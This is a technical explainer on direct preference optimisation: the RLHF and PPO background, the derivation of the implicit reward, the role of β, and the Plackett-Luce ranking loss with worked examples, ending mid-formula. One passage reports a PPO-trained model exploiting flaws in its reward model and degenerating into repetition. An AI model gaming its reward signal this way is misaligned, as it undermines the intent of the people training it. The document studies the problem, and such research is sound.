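# Direct preference optimisation and the Plackett-Luce ranking loss: training a language model as its own reward model

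## Learning from human preferences with a reward model and PPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which answers to a prompt are better than others. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, on people's judgements so that it can score any answer. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO instead turns the same judgements into a loss on the language model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

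The common form of that loss takes two answers, one preferred and one rejected. A more general form takes a ranked list of answers and uses the Plackett-Luce statistical model of rankings. Both forms keep RLHF's data and training objective and differ only in how they optimise it, so explaining DPO requires explaining RLHF first.

### The language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has already written. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the rule that gives each action its probability is the policy. The policy is therefore the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers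 y to a prompt x.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Long answers have very negative log-probabilities even when every token is likely: a hundred tokens at 0.9 each add up to −10.5.

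Although the model picks tokens one by one, RLHF usually treats the complete answer as a single action. In the set-up Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy produces one answer to a prompt from a dataset, the answer receives one reward, and the episode ends.

A pretrained model is a poor starting point because it continues text where a user wants a reply. In Lambert's example, such a model may respond to the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the log-probability of those answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining but excluding the prompt tokens. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts for this step with InstructGPT, the model it presented in *Training language models to follow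 instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF then uses two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the policy, which developers train further. The other stays frozen as the reference policy, π_ref, and developers measure how far the policy has moved from it.

### Why people compare answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write a good answer, and it pushes the model towards that particular text without showing it which answers to avoid. Comparisons between answers provide that information, and Rafailov and colleagues note that people can often say which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one. Labellers could instead score each answer from one to five, but they would then have to decide what a "four" means.

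Comparisons are noisy all the same. OpenAI found that its trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. A statistical model of such choices has to leave room for the worse answer to win sometimes. The Bradley-Terry model does so by giving each answer a reward r and making the chance of winning depend on the difference between rewards:

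P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so people should prefer A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Two labellers who followed this formula independently would agree on only 61% of such pairs (0.73² + 0.27²). If every pair had the same reward difference, it would have to be about 1.6 to produce the 72.6% agreement that OpenAI observed.

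In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as rewards of 2 and 1, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards for a given prompt. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

### Fitting the reward model

Comparisons alone are not enough to train the policy, because it changes with every update and keeps producing new answers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) points out that people cannot judge all these answers before the next update, so a reward model scores them instead. The reward model is a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, with a small linear layer in place of the part that predicts the next token. It takes the prompt and the complete answer as input, and the new layer converts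 its internal state at the last token into a single number.

Developers fit this network by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters under which the choices that people actually made are most probable. With y_w for the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), the loss to minimise is

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where E is the average over the dataset. If the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1, the pair contributes −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. A tie contributes 0.69, and a winner that trails by 1 contributes 1.31. Training therefore raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and most strongly on the pairs that the network has in the wrong order.

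To gather comparisons for InstructGPT faster, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. It then split each ranking of K answers into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs it implied, so a ranking of four gave 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36. The reward-model dataset covered 33,000 training prompts.

Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each answer in a list of nine appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. OpenAI then kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses in one step. The network had to process each answer only once, so a list of nine took 9 forward passes instead of 36, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. The loss still treated each ranking as a set of pairwise comparisons, whereas the Plackett-Luce model gives a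 probability to the whole order.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

In the last stage the policy trains against the fitted reward model. Maximising the score alone would be unsafe, since the reward model is only an estimate and is most reliable on answers like those people compared. RLHF therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

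The average runs over prompts from the dataset and answers sampled from the policy. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures the distance between the two distributions:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It grows large when the policy favours answers that the reference almost never gives. The number β sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalised.

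To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half.

| Policy's probability for the better answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.37 | 1.86 | 1.53 |
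| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 1.35 |

The policy scores highest by nearly always choosing the better answer when β is small. With β = 1, the best of these four probabilities is 0.75, and a policy that nearly always chooses the better answer scores lower than the untrained policy.

A real prompt has too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence with the log-ratio of each sampled answer. Because that log-ratio is a sum over tokens, OpenAI applied the penalty token by token.

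According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is not always enough. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained models on questions from the StackExchange forums, and their standard PPO model fell into repeating its answers despite several attempts to prevent it. With GPT-4 as the judge, that model's expected win rate against the other methods they tested was 49.4%, below the 51.7% of the supervised model it had started from. They attribute this to flaws in the reward model that PPO exploited.

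### What PPO does, and what it costs

Ordinary gradient descent can't optimise the objective directly, because the answers are sampled as discrete tokens and no gradient passes back through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning instead tries answers and makes the good ones more likely. For language models, PPO usually uses four networks.

| Network | Starts as | State during PPO | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
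| Policy | Fine-tuned model | Training | Writes answers |
| Reference policy | Fine-tuned model | Frozen | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Model fitted to comparisons | Frozen | Scores finished answers |
| Value network | Copy of the reward model | Training | Predicts the reward to come from a partial answer |

*HetRL* (2025) divides one step of the algorithm into six tasks. The policy first generates a batch of answers. The reward model, the reference policy and the value network can then process these answers in parallel. The last two tasks update the policy and the value network.

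The value network is there because one score for a whole answer says little about which tokens earned it. Comparing the reward with the value network's prediction gives each token an advantage, A, which is positive when things turned out better than expected from that point. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, within limits. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises the average of

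min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a good token brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. This clipping restrains each round of updates, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference policy.

Santacroce and colleagues estimated that all this takes more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, they put the figure at about 220 gigabytes, at a time when a large data-centre GPU held 80. They scaled this up from smaller measurements because they judged the full run too expensive to attempt. A technique called LoRA, which freezes the main weights and trains small added matrices, reduced the total to 68 gigabytes. So the memory problem was already partly solved in 2023, but training was still slow. Their LoRA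 version took 18.8 seconds per example, of which 17.2 went on running the networks and only 1.5 on updating them.

PPO still takes a long time in recent measurements, though the time is split differently. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a PPO step on eight A100 GPUs took a median of 582 seconds, 181 of them spent generating answers, and a run of 300 steps used 388 GPU-hours. The paper also reports that, for a network with P parameters and a batch of T tokens, reading the text once takes about 2PT operations and a training update about 6PT, so a PPO step takes 16PT plus generation. The rewards in that run came from labels. A learned reward model and a reference policy of the same size would each add 2PT, for a total of 20PT. Supervised fine-tuning on the same tokens takes 6PT and requires no generation.

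PPO also has many settings to tune, and Santacroce and colleagues warn that results vary from one implementation to the next. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) rates it the most complex to train of the standard alignment methods. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still calls it the most common algorithm for learned reward models, and cuts its peak memory by 27% and its step time by 19% by using one frozen network as both reward model and value network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *MemFactory* (2026) adopts to save memory, drops the value network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. Both approaches still require sampling fresh answers.

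In 2023, several groups looked for a simpler approach and tried to work preference data directly into a supervised loss. Rafailov and colleagues, who described RLHF as complex and often unstable, returned to the KL-penalised objective, which has an exact solution that relates the reward to the policy's own probabilities. Their method trains on a fixed set of comparisons and needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and its frozen reference.

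## How a policy's log-probabilities can stand in for a reward

PPO improves the policy by trial and error, but the objective it pursues also has an exact solution. For any reward r and any β above zero, the policy with the highest KL-penalised reward is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

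The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. DPO inverts this formula to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal.

### Deriving the optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective from RLHF is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The reward r is the same as β log exp(r/β), so both terms in the brackets fit into one logarithm:

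J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the terms π_ref · exp(r/β) added up to one. They add up to Z(x), so each of them equals Z(x) · π*(y | x). Substituting that and taking Z(x) out of the sum gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The objective then equals β log Z(x).

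In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, rewards of 2 and 1, and β = 1, the formula gives the better answer a probability of 0.731. This is close to 0.75, the best-scoring of the four probabilities in the table.

The result is older than DPO. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. They also showed that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that variational inference, a standard method for approximating posteriors, rests on the same argument.

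### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formula does not give developers a usable policy because they cannot compute Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) takes these answers to be all finite sequences of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ answers that are twenty tokens long.

Developers could estimate Z(x) by sampling answers from the reference policy and averaging exp(r/β), but Rafailov and colleagues consider that this also takes a lot of computation. One reason is that rare answers can dominate the average. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000. An answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 samples can therefore outweigh all the others together, and a small sample would usually miss it.

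DPO gets round the problem by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. Computing it requires only the answer's log-probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy, each of which is a sum over tokens. If an answer has a log-probability of −45 under the reference policy and −40 under the trained policy, its implicit reward at β = 0.1 is 0.5. The second term contains Z(x), but it has the same value for every answer to a given prompt.

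A prompt with three possible answers shows both directions of the calculation. Let β = 1.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. The last column recovers the rewards, each lowered by log Z = 1.027, so the gaps between answers are still exactly 1.

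Answer B has a higher reward than A, but its probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which acts as a baseline for the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues relate this baseline to the value network in PPO. Omitting the baseline would not change the best policy, but it could make PPO's gradient estimates very noisy, so PPO has to learn one. The implicit reward already has the baseline subtracted.

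### Why the missing constant does not matter

The implicit reward differs from the original reward by an amount that nobody can compute. To show that this is harmless, Rafailov and colleagues group reward functions into equivalence classes. Two rewards belong to the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

In the three-answer example, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (5, 6, 7) and (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) all belong to one class.

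Lemma 1 of the DPO paper states that rewards in the same class, which differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, predict the same preferences, because f(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Lemma 2 states that rewards in the same class have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every term π_ref · exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β), but it multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy's probabilities don't change. The absolute level of the rewards can't be inferred from comparisons, but it has no effect on the optimal policy.

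By Theorem 1, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The proof is that subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives β log(π*/π_ref), by the rearranged formula. The result is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

Each class contains only one such reward. If two policies gave rewards in the same class, the probabilities of one would equal those of the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets add up to one, so that factor must be one and the policies must be identical. In the example, (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) is the only member of its class that a policy's log-ratios can produce. DPO therefore loses no generality by writing the reward in this form, because for any preferences a Bradley-Terry reward can describe, there is a policy whose log-ratios describe them too.

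The theorem requires a reference policy that gives every possible answer nonzero probability. If π_ref(y | x) were zero, the log-ratio would be undefined, and π* would also give that answer zero probability however high its reward. Language models formally meet this condition because they compute next-token probabilities with softmax, which always returns positive numbers, and an answer's probability is the product of these. That product can still be so small that the answer would never appear in practice.

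The derivation also assumes that the policy can express the optimum. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe this as a tabular policy class, in which the probability of every answer to every prompt can be set freely. A real network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, and Korbak and colleagues had already warned that a language model might not be able to represent π*. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF and DPO can both recover the optimal policy when the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the optimum. Gopalan and colleagues show that when the policy cannot express the optimum, DPO finds an approximation that depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers.

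### The pairwise DPO loss

Substituting the rearranged formula for both rewards in the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( [β log(π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) + β log Z(x)] )

The two β log Z(x) terms cancel because both answers respond to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts would have different partition functions, so the terms would not cancel. The terms also cancel for ranked lists under the Plackett-Luce model, provided all the answers in a list share a prompt.

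What is left is the probability of a human choice, written entirely in terms of the policy and its reference. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π*, where θ stands for the network's weights. It then looks for the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

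This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. For each pair, developers compute the policy's log-probabilities for both answers, subtract the reference policy's, multiply by β and apply the loss. The policy never has to generate text. The reference policy and the answers don't change, so developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once before training.

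Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −40. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Every pair starts at this value, whatever β is. Suppose training then moves the log-probabilities to −48 and −43. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The difference of 0.5 gives the human choice a probability of 0.62, and the loss drops to 0.47. The rejected answer is still about 150 times as probable as the preferred one, because the loss depends on how far each answer's log-probability has moved from the reference, not on which answer is more probable.

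The choice of reference policy therefore matters. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference policy generates the answers that people compare. When developers reuse a public dataset, the natural reference is the fine-tuned model that generated its answers. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

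### What the gradient does

The gradient shows how one pair changes the network. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

∇L_DPO = −β · E[ σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)) ]

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign at the front. The update therefore follows the last bracket, raising the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The reference policy does not appear in this bracket because its weights are fixed during training.

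The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) weights the pair by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that people would prefer the rejected response y_l to the chosen response y_w.

| Implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

A pair in the wrong order has a weight near one, and the weight shrinks as the implicit reward comes to agree with the human choice. (The appendix to the DPO paper prints this factor with its sign reversed, which would give the largest weight to pairs already in the right order. The version in the main text is the correct one.)

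Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's without this weight. On summarisation, the model produced long strings of the word "when". They blame the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the unweighted method can keep reducing its loss by making rejected answers less likely. In DPO the weight shrinks once a pair is clearly in the right order, though it never reaches zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so both answers can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more.

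### What "no reward model" means

DPO fits a reward without a separate network to score answers. It uses the same kind of comparisons, preference model and maximum-likelihood fitting as RLHF, but defines the reward as the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the policy and its reference model assign to an answer. Training the policy therefore also adjusts the reward. After training, anyone with both models can compute this implicit reward for any answer, including those outside the dataset.

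DPO also needs no separate search for the best policy after fitting the reward, because any policy π_θ is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward. Substituting r̂ = β log(π_θ/π_ref) into the formula for the optimum gives Z(x) = 1 and returns π_θ. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe DPO and related methods as supervised learning of a reward function that determines the policy, but add that this does not fully explain how the methods behave.

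The guarantee covers only the implicit reward, which may be a poor estimate of what people want. PPO's reward model has the same weakness, but unlike PPO, the DPO loss uses only the answers in its dataset. The loss also doesn't measure the KL divergence, so the KL constraint enters only through the reference policy and β.

### What β does in practice

In the formula for π*, β sets how much a difference in reward changes the policy. In the three-answer example, the best answer starts with a probability of 0.2. Its probability under π* is 0.256 at β = 5, 0.529 at β = 1, 0.801 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1.

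β has a similar effect in DPO, which fits preferences rather than known rewards. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus the log-ratio of the rejected one, so that the loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ). If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, βΔ has to reach 1 to match that rate, which requires Δ = 1 at β = 1, Δ = 10 at β = 0.1 and Δ = 100 at β = 0.01. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that with a smaller β, the model has to lower the probability of rejected answers further to fit the same preference.

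The value of β depends on both the strength of the KL penalty and how noisy the comparisons are. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the scale of this noise at one. If labellers' choices instead have a noise scale of s and the KL penalty has strength λ, the β in the DPO loss equals λ/s, as Kruzhilov (2026) notes in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested smaller values on two 7-billion-parameter models, using about 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The first two columns of results below give length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The last two give the share of held-out pairs that the Mistral model ordered correctly, first by implicit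 reward and then by the policy's plain probability.

| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Correct by implicit reward | Correct by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 76.6% | 70.4% |

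Both models did best with a β well below the common setting of 0.1, but the best value for Mistral was too small for Tulu 2. The last column helps explain the benefit of a small β. At 0.1 the policy stays so close to its reference that it rarely reverses the reference's ranking of two answers, and the preferred answer is more probable in only about half the pairs. A smaller β allows more reversals, but it also produces more extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens, which Liu and colleagues think probably cause the degeneration.

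Even so, β alone does not determine how far the policy moves from its reference, and the length of training needs as much attention. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β. The final divergence depended clearly on β, but the smallest model ended much further from its reference than the larger ones at the same settings. As divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. In runs with a small β, the best result often came after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training increased the divergence while making the answers worse.

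The learning rate matters too, because β multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −β/2, so halving β halves the first update under plain gradient descent. Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at a fixed learning rate. The final divergence was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002. Still smaller values are meant to permit larger changes, but the gradients were so weak that the policy stayed near its reference.

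Kruzhilov explains the pattern by assuming that learning on a pair effectively stops when the gradient falls below some threshold τ. The pair then ends at

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

for β above 2τ, and does not move at all for smaller values. The final Δ is largest when β is about 4.6τ. The threshold depends on the training set-up, so the best β in one experiment need not carry over to another. Optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each update by the size of recent gradients, hide much of the effect until β is very small. In the range that Liu and colleagues tested, the usual reading of β still fits their results: smaller values allowed the policy to depart further from its reference.

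Finding a good β normally means training several models. The closed-form optimum makes it possible to approximate this search with less compute, because the optimal policies for different values of β differ only in how strongly they weight the same rewards. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the policy under a slightly different β by averaging the logits (the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities) of the current policy and the reference. It uses these estimates to adjust β for each preference pair during training.

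Developers who train several models cannot use the DPO loss to choose between them. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a run with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 has the same loss, 0.31, as a run with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100. Kruzhilov found runs that had almost identical loss curves but differed several-fold in their divergence from the reference model. To compare the models, developers have to measure the divergence directly and judge each model's answers.

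## The Plackett-Luce loss over a ranked list of answers

Pairwise DPO learns from one preferred and one rejected answer, but preference data often comes as longer rankings, such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT and split into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model lets developers train on a whole ranking without splitting it. Putting DPO's implicit reward into this model produces PL-DPO, a form of the DPO loss for lists of any length.

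### A model of rankings

In *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, Hunter (2004) traces the Bradley-Terry formula for pairwise comparisons to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, published 23 years before Bradley and Terry's own. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce considered choices from larger sets. His choice axiom holds that the odds of picking one item over another stay the same whatever other items are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows that each item has a positive weight and that people pick it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight of the available items. If the weights are exp(r), where r is an item's reward, this rule is a softmax over rewards.

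A series of such choices makes a ranking. The labeller picks the best answer from the list, removes it, and repeats until only one is left. Hunter credits Pendergrass and Bradley (1960) with the formula for rankings of three, and Marden (1995) with the name "Plackett-Luce". Plackett presented the model in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) and applied it to election votes, among other data. According to Nagpal's *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025), Plackett and Luce arrived at the model independently.

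Plackett's general framework allows up to K! − 1 parameters for the orders of K objects, which is 23 for four answers and 362,879 for nine. The version that Henery (2008), in *Permutation Probabilities as Models for Horse Races*, calls Plackett's first-order model needs only one reward per answer. If y₁ is the best answer and y_K the worst, the probability of the ranking is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = ∏ₖ [ exp(r(x, yₖ)) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(r(x, yⱼ)) ]

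The product runs over k from 1 to K, and each sum covers answer k and every answer ranked below it. The last factor is always 1 because only one answer remains, so a ranking of K answers involves K − 1 real choices.

The same formula appears in medical statistics, in the Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how patients' characteristics affect the time until an event such as death. For each event, the model gives the probability that it happens to a particular patient among those still at risk. That patient then leaves the group, just as a chosen answer leaves the list. Nagpal points out that the resulting likelihood has exactly the Plackett-Luce form.

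### Substituting the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues derive the list loss in an appendix to the DPO paper. As in the pairwise case, they replace each reward with the implicit reward plus β log Z(x). Let gₖ be the implicit reward, or score, of the answer in place k:

gₖ = β log [π_θ(yₖ | x) / π_ref(yₖ | x)]

The choice at stage k then has the probability

exp(gₖ + β log Z(x)) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(gⱼ + β log Z(x)) = Z(x)^β · exp(gₖ) / [Z(x)^β · Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(gⱼ)]

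As with pairs, the factor Z(x)^β is the same for every answer, so it cancels at each stage, however many answers have already left the list. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the PL-DPO loss:

L_PL = E[ Σₖ ( log Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(gⱼ) − gₖ ) ]

Each term is the standard loss for a classification problem in which the correct class is the best remaining answer. *C2-DPO* (2025) derives PL-DPO as K − 1 softmax classifications over shrinking lists. ListMLE is an earlier loss of this kind, used in research on ranking items such as search results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as direct maximisation of the Plackett-Luce likelihood. PL-DPO and ListMLE get their scores from different sources.

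With two answers, only one stage matters, and the loss for a list is

−log [exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂))] = −log [1 / (1 + exp(g₂ − g₁))] = −log σ(g₁ − g₂)

With two answers, the Plackett-Luce loss is the pairwise DPO loss. With longer lists, keeping only the stage that picks the overall winner gives a one-winner loss that ignores the order of the losing answers. *STAIF* (2026) uses a loss of this kind.

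At the start of training the policy equals the reference, every score is zero, and all K! orders are equally probable. The loss therefore starts at log K!, which is 0.69 for two answers, 1.79 for three, 3.18 for four and 12.80 for nine. Losses from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable, and in a dataset with mixed lengths the longer lists get more weight unless developers rescale the losses.

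### A list of three answers

Suppose a labeller ranks answer A above B and B above C. Partway through training, the policy's log-ratios for the three answers are 2, 4 and −3, so A is about 7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, B is about 55 times as probable, and C is about a twentieth as probable. At β = 0.1 the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, which wrongly puts B ahead of A.

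| Stage | Answers left | exp(score) | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | A, B, C | 1.221, 1.492, 0.741 | 1.221 / 3.454 = 0.354 | 1.040 |
| Choose B | B, C | 1.492, 0.741 | 1.492 / 2.233 = 0.668 | 0.403 |

The ranking has a probability of 0.354 × 0.668 = 0.236, and the loss is 1.443. Most of the loss comes from the choice of A, where the policy's scores don't match the labeller's ranking.

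The usual alternative is the all-pairs loss, which adds up the pairwise DPO loss over every pair in the list:

L_pairs = −E[ Σ_{i < j} log σ(gᵢ − gⱼ) ]

For this list, the all-pairs loss adds 0.798 for A against B, 0.474 for A against C, and 0.403 for B against C, for a total of 1.675. The B against C term equals the second-stage term of PL-DPO because both describe a choice between the same two answers. PL-DPO treats A's ranking above B and C as one choice out of three, while the all-pairs loss treats it as two separate wins.

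The all-pairs loss started from 2.08 (three times 0.69) and PL-DPO from 1.79, so the higher total doesn't mean that the all-pairs loss fits the ranking worse.

### The gradient, and why B goes down

Let pₖ(m) be the softmax probability of choosing answer m at stage k, when answer k and those ranked below it remain. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of answer m is

∂L/∂gₘ = p₁(m) + p₂(m) + … + pₘ(m) − 1

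Answer m takes part in every stage up to and including the one at which the labeller chose it. Each of these stages gives it a downward push equal to its probability of being chosen at that stage, and the stage at which it was chosen also gives it an upward push of one. The derivatives for the three answers are as follows.

| Answer | First stage | Second stage | Total | Effect of training on the score |
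|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.354 − 1 = −0.646 | Already chosen | −0.646 | Rises |
| B | 0.432 | 0.668 − 1 = −0.332 | 0.100 | Falls |
| C | 0.214 | 0.332 | 0.546 | Falls |

Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, so B's score falls even though the labeller preferred B to C. At the first stage, the policy gave B the highest probability, 0.432, but the labeller chose A, which pushes B's score down by 0.432. At the second stage, the labeller chose B, but B already had a probability of 0.668, so the upward push is only 1 − 0.668 = 0.332. The net push is 0.100 downward.

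The fall in B's score doesn't damage its ranking over C, because C's score falls more. If training could move the scores freely by one full step, they would change from (0.2, 0.4, −0.3) to about (0.85, 0.30, −0.85). B's lead over C would grow from 0.70 to 1.15, A would be ahead of both, and the loss would drop to 0.84.

The direction in which B moves depends on the current scores. In a list of three, B falls when

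exp(2(g_B − g_C)) − 1 > exp(g_A − g_C)

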